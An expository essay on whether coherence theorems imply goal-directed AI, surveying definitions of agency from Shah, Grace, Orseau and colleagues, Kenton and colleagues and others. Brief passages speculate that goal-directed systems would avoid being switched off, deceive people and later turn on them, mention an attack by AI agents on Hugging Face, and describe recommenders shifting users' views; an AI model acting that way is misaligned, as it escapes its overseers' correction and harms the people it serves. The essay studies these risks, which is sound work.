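One reader of Ngo's essay proposed a principled rule for grouping histories. Two histories count as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents in our world, such as a designer or natural selection, is likely to favour one over the other. No such process is likely to favour a robot that twitches left-left-right over one that twitches left-right-left, so no permitted utility function can rank one exact sequence of twitches above the others. This is a good fix, but it still has to exclude utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because every behaviour maximises those. Ngo replied that this reasoning relies on empirical facts about which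 goals to expect, and that going through coherence arguments then doesn't help very much.

He concluded that formal coherence predicts real behaviour poorly and that people should talk about "goal-directedness" instead, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note doubting that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by his overall argument.

### What if the agent already has goals?

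Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepted Shah's central point but thought he was arguing against the wrong claim. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Kosoy granted that even this claim is vacuous without further constraints, and took that as a reason to look for better assumptions. Kosoy was also sceptical of doing without goal-directed systems, because protecting people from dangerous AI would itself require sophisticated long-term plans.

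The two positions are closer than they look. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah agreed that the argument works for an agent that cares about things, provided those things are probably simple. He objected that people assumed, without saying so, that the agent cares about things. He did not think it obvious that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3 did.

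Grace granted that coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, but pointed out that they could still make some behaviour more likely. Invented numbers for the eight controllers can illustrate this. Among controllers wired at random, half will have one of the four policies that suit a single-peaked utility. Suppose that, of a hundred controllers that do maximise something, 92 have single-peaked goals about temperature and the other eight have strange goals about histories, one for each policy. Then 96 of the hundred have one of the four policies. Learning that a controller is a maximiser therefore raises the probability that it has one of the four from 50 to 96 per cent, even though a maximiser could have any of the eight. The increase depends entirely on the assumption that most maximisers have single-peaked goals. If their goals were spread evenly over the eight policies, the probability would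 stay at 50 per cent.

So Grace looked inside the agent for a reason to expect ordinary goals. She imagined an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can always explain this away, perhaps by supposing the program likes prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. But suppose the program actually likes gyms and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it has a reason to change.

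She compared this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

Grace thought such repairs would usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also get more of what it wants, because its later trades no longer undo its earlier ones.

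According to AI Impacts, the pressure operates only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to care, and treats the loss as a reason to become consistent. The agent or its makers must also be able to change its preferences. A thermostat meets none of these conditions. People meet them to some extent, but Grace noted that they still insist on inconsistent choices between gambles like the £1 million ones. She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is.

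Grace's exchange with Shah narrowed their disagreement considerably. She distinguished between *weakly* having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, and *strongly* having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that coherence might push a system from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument made sense, though he didn't know how large the effect would be. He doubted the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals". Some of the earlier confusion had come from the word "imply" in Shah's original title. He changed it to "entail" after Rob Bensinger suggested this under Grace's essay, because people also use "imply" for evidence that falls short of proof.

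Ngo was not satisfied, because he doubted that anyone could say what the real preferences inside a system are. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. Players can prove theorems about health points, which are clearly related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another commenter replied that a points system could still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed and said that economists use utilities in much the same way, but he objected to people reasoning about the design of an AI system as if utilities described how the system works.

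### Goals that behaviour cannot reveal

Even if Grace is right that the preferences inside a system matter, we can't work them out from the system's behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into a policy, well or badly. Observers see only the policy, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same one.

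The behaviour of the controller that heats a cold room and otherwise stays off has at least three explanations. The controller may want the room to be at the right temperature, and choose well. It may want the exact opposite, and always choose the worst action available. Or it may want nothing, and have a planner that ignores wants and issues the same three commands regardless. All three would behave identically in every situation, so longer observation would not distinguish them. Yet someone who wished to give the controller what it wants should help it in the first case, thwart it in the second, and would have no reason to do either in the third.

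This is a different problem from Shah's, and it makes matters worse. Shah assumed a perfect maximiser and found that some utility function always fits. Armstrong and Mindermann let the degree of rationality vary as well, and then the goal is not fixed even if the permitted goals are as tame as single-peaked preferences about temperature. They also argued that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, because the absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. (Simplicity may still do better at a more modest task, which is to decide whether a goal is worth mentioning at all.)

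People successfully attribute goals to each other all the time, but they rely on assumptions about what humans tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Those assumptions are much less reliable for a new kind of machine, so an observer may do better by examining how it works or how it came about.

### Does training supply the missing premise?

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a critic of Shah's essay returned to it in the comments and asked whether its argument was really as bad as it looked. The critic argued that almost any training process that scores later outcomes will penalise a system that runs in circles, just as natural selection works against an animal that wastes its energy that way. Training would also eliminate an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, so in the critic's view it doesn't help to reply that a system could have one. The critic mentioned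 the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a sign of what such training produces in practice.

A defender of Shah replied that the argument for danger has two parts. Someone must first give a reason to think that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and only then can they argue that a highly competent agent of that kind will do alarming things. The defender agreed that training on outcomes is a good reason, and said that developers increasingly train their systems that way. But this is the kind of reason Shah had asked for, and the coherence theorems do not provide it. The defender strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought that because this is unproven, people might still find a way to design safe ones.

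The defender is right about the logic. The critic's argument depends entirely on the scoring, so it would hardly change if nobody had ever proved a theorem about utility. But the critic's point matters more when we ask what to expect from the systems that companies build, and the example of a constantly twitching robot offers no reassurance about those.

Training does not always rule out odd preferences, as the controller shows. Suppose a trainer scores it by the next temperature, with level 3 scoring highest and level 2 next, and starts every trial in a cold room. A controller that turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is right will move back and forth between levels 2 and 3. It never meets a hot room, so its score is the same whether it would turn the heat on or off there. Training eliminates the policies that fail in the situations it covers, but leaves both of these.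 The trained controller may well turn the heat off in hot rooms, but that depends on how it learns.

Developers can also train a system by scoring something other than outcomes. They might have a supervisor rate each action as the system takes it, or build a trading program that makes the trades a pure profit-maximiser would make, except the illegal ones. Like the twitching robot, this program maximises a utility function over its own actions, but it could make a lot of money.

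## Can we reserve the word "agent" for systems that goals explain best?

The twitching robot maximises a utility function, but we can predict that it will twitch without knowing that. Under a stricter test, a system would count as an agent only if a goal explains its behaviour *better* than its mechanism does. Dennett excluded the lectern on similar grounds. Ronny Fernandez proposed this test for maximisers of expected utility in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, and researchers at DeepMind and the University of Sussex turned much the same idea into a calculation.

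### Two programs for a twitching robot

Fernandez calls a system an agent only if modelling it as a maximiser is more efficient than modelling it mechanically. The maximiser model may save effort. For example, a chess player can predict a program's next move by asking what she would play to win, instead of working through the code. This is faster, though her prediction will sometimes be wrong.

A model can also be more efficient because it is shorter. A computer program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores highest on a utility function made to fit the twitching. Both programs make the same predictions, but the second is much longer. Fernandez compared explaining the twitching with a utility function to blaming a misfortune on a witch down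 the street, which is also a bad explanation.

Fernandez expected most systems that pass this test to pursue instrumental goals such as survival and computing power. An observer who knows a system's goal better than its exact behaviour can often predict what it will do by imagining what she would do with that goal, and for many goals she would avoid being switched off. One reader thought this link to danger was the definition's main virtue. He wrote that if a system fails the test, there is no reason, without further information, to expect it to deceive people and later turn on them.

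### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) imagines an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. She can treat the system as a *device* by giving a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "below 19 degrees, switch the heating on". Or she can treat it as an *agent* by naming a goal and working out which actions would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes.

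She doesn't know which device or which agent she might be looking at, so she considers many of each:

1. She gives every possible device a weight, with more weight for simpler ones. If a device's description is ℓ bits (binary digits) long in some programming language, its weight could be 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves it.
2. She multiplies each device's weight by the probability that this device would have behaved as the system did, and adds up the results. Call the total D.
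3. She does the same for the possible agents, weighting them by the simplicity of their goals. Call that total A.
4. She assumes beforehand that the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an agent is then A / (A + D).

The following illustration uses invented lengths. It assumes that each system has one good description of each kind and that both descriptions predict its behaviour perfectly.

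| System | Length as a device | Length as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 10 bits | 20 bits | about 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0.5 |
| Game-playing network | 1,000,000 bits | 300 bits | almost exactly 1 |

For the stone, the calculation is 2^−20 / (2^−10 + 2^−20), which equals 1/1,025. Orseau and colleagues explained that the goal is the longer description here because someone who says that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola and not another curve. Newton's laws give the curve directly.

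The thermostat lies on the boundary because its goal and its mechanism are about equally easy to state. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues described the thermostat as on a "knife edge" and, following Dennett, as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

Their game-playing example was the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. The full program also searched ahead through possible moves, but the network alone can play at a high level just by reacting to the current position. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. So a purely reactive system can be an agent under this definition, although Carlsmith's definition, which requires planning,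 might well exclude it.

Assuming perfect prediction makes the network's goal look like a better explanation than it is, because the network doesn't always play the best move. Suppose that an observer who knows only the goal gives a probability of 1/4 to each move the network actually makes. That is equivalent to adding 2 bits to the agent description for every move. After 100 moves, the agent description is 500 bits long, which is still far shorter than the full list of numbers. But the list predicts every move exactly, so it stays at a million bits, and after about half a million moves it is the shorter description. The better explanation therefore depends partly on how much behaviour there is to explain, and an observer who watches for long enough will conclude that the network is a device. She could add the network's typical mistakes to the agent description, but that would make it longer.

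For a system on the boundary, the result also depends on how the observer measures the length of a description. In the method above, she counts the bits needed to state the goal but not those needed for the procedure that works out the best actions. Orseau and colleagues noticed that in one version of their method this could make everything look like an agent, and suggested doubling the length of the goal to compensate. If we do this for the thermostat in the table, its agent description grows from 20 bits to 40, and the probability that it is an agent falls from 0.5 to about one in a million.

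Device descriptions have a similar problem. If any computer program can count as a device, then one device is a program that works out how to win at go and plays accordingly. Its description consists of a 300-bit goal and a general planning procedure. If the procedure takes 1,000 bits, the network has a device description of 1,300 bits, not a million. The network still counts as an agent, but the device it is compared with is itself a planner. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing computing time as well as length, which counts heavily against describing an agent as a device in this way.

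### A triangle among balloons

The experimenters tested the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. They could steer a triangle up, down, left or right along any path. The question was whether each path looked more like the work of a device or of an agent.

A device can register only its own last move and what is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 possible situations, and with four moves available in each, there are more than 280 trillion fixed rules. The observer learns the rule as she watches. When the triangle first meets a situation, she gives each move a probability of 1/4. If it makes the same move there every time, she raises the probability of that move to 2/5, then to 1/2, and so on. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and it can make mistakes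 at any fixed rate.

The table shows how well each kind of description predicted six paths. The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten in probability.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
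| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The simple rule probably explains the wall-turning triangle better than a goal of avoiding walls would, though Orseau and colleagues admitted that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid them. The rule predicts the triangle's next move, whereas the goal gives little idea of it, because almost any move in open space avoids the walls. The comparison could not have favoured this goal in any case, because it was not one of the four included.

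The roundabout route took 66 steps, although the shortest would have taken 36. The method still gave this path higher odds in favour of an agent than the direct one, nearly 100,000 to 1 compared with about 940 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explained that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The odds measure how strongly the evidence favours a goal, so even a clumsy system can receive high odds.

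The method classified the random path as a device, with a probability of 0.92, but neither description fit the path well. Giving all four moves equal probability at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than both. The method only compares its two descriptions with each other, so it can favor one even when both are poor.

The triangle that changed direction is the most revealing case. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand that nobody noticed. Orseau and colleagues therefore let their agents switch goals occasionally. When they did not allow this, the agent description scored 92.1, and the same path looked like the work of a device. The result depended on whether the observer considered agents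 that switch goals. The method penalizes each switch, so a system that "changed its mind" at every step would be better explained some other way. Still, an observer may assign a low probability of agency only because they have thought of too few goals.

### Laptops and mice

Shah replied to Fernandez that the definition captures something important about how people use the idea of a goal, but proves too much as an argument about AI risk. Many people without technical knowledge have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, so the argument would imply that they should worry about it taking over the world.

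His earlier essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes two meanings of "It is pursuing a goal." The statement can be about the system, meaning that the goal predicts its behaviour accurately even in new situations, or about our ignorance, meaning that we have no better idea of what the system will do. Someone who can instantly name the day of the week for any date seems very intelligent until he explains the trick. If we attribute a goal to an AI system only because we don't understand it, we should be less confident that the goal predicts its behaviour in extreme situations.

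The laptop is a good objection to a definition based on whatever model a particular person happens to have, but a weaker one to a definition that also depends on how well the model predicts. A laptop's owner may say that it wants to ruin her presentation, but this won't help her predict when it will next freeze. A chess program's goal helps even the programmer who wrote the code to predict its moves. We can therefore ask whether a goal still helps someone who understands the mechanism. This removes the effect of ordinary ignorance, but the answer still partly depends on the observer, because a programmer with unlimited time would not need the goal.

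Observers may also disagree because they use different languages, and a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Fernandez pointed out that for any two programming languages, this can change the comparison by at most a fixed number of bits. That change is unlikely to matter for the game-playing network in the illustration, where the gap is nearly a million bits, but it can matter for the thermostat. In a language that can express "keep it near the setting" in 3 bits, while the switching rule still takes 20, the probability that the thermostat is an agent rises from 0.5 to more than 0.9999. We can therefore expect observers to agree about systems whose goals are far simpler than their mechanisms, but to keep disagreeing about systems like the thermostat.

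Even if everyone agrees that a system is an agent, it may be harmless. A defender of Fernandez's definition replied to Shah that the definition should also explain why a mouse behaves like an agent, and that it would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. He thought that a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser in our best model of it becomes more powerful. This is sensible, but it means that the probability of agency is the wrong measure of danger. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon already scores about 0.999, so a much more powerful agent could hardly score higher.

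Shah's essay illustrates a further difficulty with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table. They play identically, so an observer who has watched only ordinary games must give both the same probability of being an agent. But if the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the program that works from the rules still plays perfectly, while the other plays terribly. AlphaGo's policy network is presumably more like the table in this respect, and would keep playing to surround territory even if the rules changed to reward having less of it.

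Arguments about dangerous AI usually concern new situations, such as the first time someone tries to turn a system off. A goal that explains a system's past behaviour very well may not predict what it will do then. An observer has more reason to trust the prediction if the goal has still explained the system's behaviour after several changes in the rules.

### What does the measurement measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which a later section explains, but they apply the conclusion to behavioural measures in general.

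Some of their examples involve goals that the system can't affect. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases cause little trouble for Orseau and colleagues, because if all four moves are equally good, the goal gives each a probability of 1/4. That is no better than guessing, so the goal doesn't help explain the mouse's behavior.

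The exact goal is harder to identify. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would still run if someone replaced the cheese with mozzarella. Observers can always describe a goal in more detail, and many such descriptions predict the same path.

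Orseau and colleagues can partly avoid this problem because they add up the contributions of all the goals. Their observer can be confident that the mouse has *some* goal without knowing which one. But safety often depends on which goal a system has. For example, someone who wants to keep the mouse away from the cheese by giving it other food needs to know whether it is hungry or just likes cheese.

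Other agents make the calculation much harder. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To work out the best move, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer who ignores this and treats the other mouse as part of the environment may mistake a bluff for a lack of interest in the cheese.

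Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals inside the system, an approach that might avoid the observer's choices. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not store goals in a recognisable form, since many different arrangements of numbers can produce the same behaviour. They conceded that the classifiers' limitations may be to blame, although both types they tried failed. The experiment is fairly weak evidence about large AI systems, because the networks were tiny and sorting points into two groups may not count as a goal.

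Orseau and colleagues would probably accept much of this criticism. They called their definition "relative" and their probability subjective, and said that the probability includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. But a relation between a model and a system can be a fact. Whether a key fits a lock depends on the key and the lock, but not on who is holding the key. Similarly, two observers who agree on the devices, the goals and the language will calculate the same probability for the same path, which may differ from what either of them expected.

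Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. But they would rather watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first deciding what the systems want. They acknowledge that people may later use AI systems in ways the simulations did not cover.

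### A goal for every machine

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) asked which combinations of goals and beliefs someone could attribute to a system without contradiction, rather than which explanation is best. They represent a combination as an imaginary environment in which a success may occur at each step. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would maximise the chance of at least one success there. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

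They found that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, and that if a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is an imaginary environment in which that behaviour is better than any other. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the proof.

The construction, which is Shah's with beliefs added, is easy to apply to a thermostat. Suppose the temperature readings are random and each step brings success with probability 3/4, as long as the thermostat has always switched exactly as a real one would. The first time it does anything else, success becomes permanently impossible. The real thermostat is certain to succeed eventually, because the probability of failing n times in a row is (1/4)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A thermostat that departs from the rule on its first move gets only one chance, and fails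 with probability 1/4. So we can consistently say that the real thermostat wants to succeed and believes that it must switch exactly as it does or lose any chance of success.

McGregor and colleagues call the result a "no-go theorem" of a sort and say it challenges the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge succeeds against anyone who calls a system an agent merely because a goal fits, but it is less serious for Orseau and colleagues, who also consider the length of the description. The imaginary world has to contain the thermostat's whole switching rule, plus the arrangements for success and doom. If those arrangements take 30 bits, the description takes 50 bits, compared with 20 for the plain rule, and it raises the probability that the thermostat is an agent by only about one in a billion.

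But the theorem does show how much the distinction between agents and devices depends on the preference for short descriptions. An observer can't draw that distinction from behaviour alone, and must also decide which descriptions count as simple.

McGregor and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. They acknowledge that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent but not which are better or more natural, and they call this a crucial missing component. They regard the variety of permissible attributions as a strength, because they think an observer chooses both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. They don't insist that thermostats are really agents. Even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important, McGregor and colleagues think it is worth having a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves *as if* it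 were an agent.

They suspect that the missing component may involve limits on what a system can remember or compute. Their example is a driver with no memory who wants to leave a motorway at the second of endless identical exits. She can't tell whether she has already passed an exit, so she can only continue with some fixed probability p at each one. She succeeds if she continues once and then turns off, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, which gives her a one in four chance. She looks as though she is tossing a coin, and any driver who could count to two would do better, but no driver without memory could. To recognise that she is doing as well as she can, an observer has to know that she has no memory, and watching where she turns off isn't enough to be sure of that.

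## Is the thermostat the agent, or the people who built it?

An observer who only watches a system can mistake luck for purpose. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, "it wants to stop the water" fits its behaviour perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. Widening the pipe would settle the matter, because a plumber trying to stop the water would fetch a bigger rock, whereas the rock itself would stay the same size.

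Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The idea is that agents act for reasons. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

### Changing how the world works

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A step to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a step to the left with probability 0.3.

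In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. Here the arrows run from the mouse's step to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a *mechanism*, which represents the rule that determines the variable's value. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the step is the mouse's policy. Pushing the mouse one square to the left changes its position once, while changing the ice affects how every later step turns into a position.

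The test then works roughly like this:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and let the mouse play many rounds so that it can learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese starts stepping left. It also starts stepping left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it slides the wrong way three times out of four.
2. Cut the step off from its effects. If the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does, its policy should no longer depend on where the cheese is. A policy that still changes is changing for some other reason.
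3. To find the goal, cut each candidate off from whatever follows it. If position no longer affects the mouse's chance of cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing in the diagram follows from getting the cheese, and the mouse goes on adapting to where the cheese is, so the cheese is the goal.

Without the second step, some accidental changes would pass the test. Imagine that a faulty new heater leaks steam, and the damp makes the thermostat stick. The thermostat's rule has changed because the heater changed, but the thermostat would have stuck even if its switch had not been connected to anything.

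Kenton and colleagues proved that their full procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond in the best possible way to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter any mechanism so that the agent can take the change into account. Real mice don't always respond that well, so a mouse that keeps stepping to the right after the cheese has moved may not be an agent, or it may be slow to learn or not have noticed the change.

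### The heater that cools

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on below 19 degrees, so a room at 18 degrees keeps getting colder. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent, because it keeps its old rule even though switching the heater on now has the opposite effect.

If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on. Its output has changed, but it is still following the same rule. It therefore meets the 1943 feedback definition but not this one, which requires the rule itself to change.

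If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it *is* an agent.

Including the makers works for almost any artefact, so it may look like a trick. Even the rock in the pipe meets the definition if we include a plumber who chose it for its size. In both cases the people do all the adapting, so we could remove the thermostat or the rock and still have an agent. But Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider the makers as an insight, since simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On this view, the thermostat's goal of keeping the room at about 20 degrees is real, but it is a fact about why people built the thermostat that way.

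### A trained policy and the process that trained it

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make actions that lead to high scores more likely. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights.

Suppose a toy car has learned in this way to steer round a track, and someone swaps its steering wires so that "left" turns it right. If its weights are frozen, the car will probably leave the track at the first bend on every attempt. If the developers repeat the training with the wires swapped, they will get a car that gives the opposite steering commands and stays on the track. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

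The thermostat's designers have to find out about the rewired heater before they can respond to it, but this training process can change the car's steering using only the car's scores, even if nobody knows about the wires. A training process can therefore adapt a policy to features of the world that its developers have never noticed.

### When the tools change during a task

A system with a fixed program can still adapt to a change if it can receive information about that change. Suppose someone invents a kind of chess in which bishops move like knights. If a programmer updates a chess program's list of legal moves, the program will search for good moves under the new rules without further help. With the thermostat, she would have to work out the new switching rule herself and build it in.

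A language-model agent can be told in plain English that its commands now have different effects. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and must not lose any files. Halfway through, it receives a message that the "archive" command now deletes files and the "delete" command archives them. If it starts using "delete" for the files it must keep, has it changed its policy?

Reading the message does not change the language-model agent's weights. If its policy is the rule that takes all the text it has received and produces the next command, that hasn't changed either, because the rule always included one response for ordinary tools and another for swapped ones. But we could also describe the mouse as following one fixed rule from everything it has ever experienced to its next step. Kenton and colleagues instead treat the mouse's policy as what it does in a round after it has learned about the ice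 and the cheese. If we treat the language-model agent the same way, its policy is what it does with files after reading the message, and that has changed.

The agent must also change commands for the right reason. To test this, an experimenter could tell it that neither command does anything any more. An agent that had been choosing commands for their effects would then have no reason to prefer either, while one that merely copied whichever command the latest message mentioned would keep copying.

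Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton's definition and reach a similar conclusion. They credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, meaning that they adjust to a conversation without changing their weights, and say that thermostats do not adapt at all. They also mention advanced robotic grippers that update their own policies, for example when one gripper becomes less responsive. But they rate a language model's grasp of consequences below a self-driving car's, because they think the language model merely associates prompts with responses, while the car models what steering and braking will do. These classifications are not experimental results. A trial would be needed to show whether a particular agent could cope with swapped commands, and an agent that could might still fail to cope with a subtler change.

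### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

The result of the test depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer, which controls nothing. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds the thermometer from it, and the readings are either correct or not. In a diagram with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if she leaves out the readings instead.

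Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about what to count. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. In their view, an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these conditions.

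The boundary between an agent and its surroundings could go in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. To identify the source of an action, the observer must choose causal variables, as with the thermometer. Without some principle for excluding silly goals, she can attribute goals too easily, as with the twitching robot. She must also decide what counts as adaptation. As with the language-model agent, a fixed policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if it must respond differently to the same input.

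*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system. The objection is weak when applied to the choice of system boundary. If someone rewires the heater, the thermostat alone keeps following the same rule, while a system that includes its designers changes the rule. People who draw the boundary differently can agree on both facts because they are describing different systems.

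The objection has more force for adaptation. Two people could agree on where the language-model agent begins and ends, and on what it would do in every experiment, and still disagree about whether it adapts. The observer's choice of description language causes a similar problem for Orseau and colleagues. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. They themselves suggest that people might choose frames for their power to predict or explain, and they offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof.

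### Goals that come from outside

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) would leave none of these choices to the observer. Abel and colleagues adapted their four conditions from this paper, but the original conditions are stricter. An agent must define its own boundary, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms that come from the system itself.

Their clearest example is a bacterium that swims towards food. It continually rebuilds itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It drives its own movement, and it falls apart if it doesn't find enough food. It can therefore fail by a standard that no observer had to supply, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A kitten warmed by its mother is not an agent in that interaction because the mother does the acting, even though being warm is good for the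 kitten by its own standard. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm of theirs.

A thermostat fails these conditions even before anyone rewires the heater, because the householder chooses the target of 20 degrees and the thermostat is no worse off if the room stays at 12. However, an agent doesn't have to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for other self-sustaining organisations, and Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this kind of approach can show that some systems containing people are autonomous agents. A heating company might qualify, since it has to keep selling thermostats to survive.

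Barandiaran and colleagues also argue against leaving the boundary to observers. If a system is an individual only because an observer marks it off from its surroundings, then the observer, who must also be an individual, needs another observer, and so on forever. This argument works against the view that observers create the systems they describe, but not against the experimenter with the heater, who merely chooses which of several existing systems to study.

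The two definitions can give opposite results. If someone reversed the effect of a bacterium's swimming movements, the bacterium might well keep following its old rule and swim away from its food. It would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test, although its norms are its own. The language-model agent that copes with swapped commands passes that test, but Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents, because they do not produce themselves through their own activity or generate their own norms or goals.

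### Whose goals should a safety analysis examine?

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what could adapt over the period in question. If someone rewires a house's heater, the thermostat's fixed rule determines what happens that night. The designers' goals become relevant when they bring out next year's model. Similarly, someone predicting what an AI system will do during a task should examine the finished system, including what it can learn from the text it receives, and should look at what the training process rewards when predicting how later versions will change.

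Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the training data matter too. People worry that systems that recommend online content may push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, had earlier proposed with others that such a system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not the clicks it actually gets. They judged that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's mind. But developers commonly build such models from records of past users' clicks. If content changed people's opinions differently, those records would differ, and so would the predictions and recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues count as goal-directed influence.

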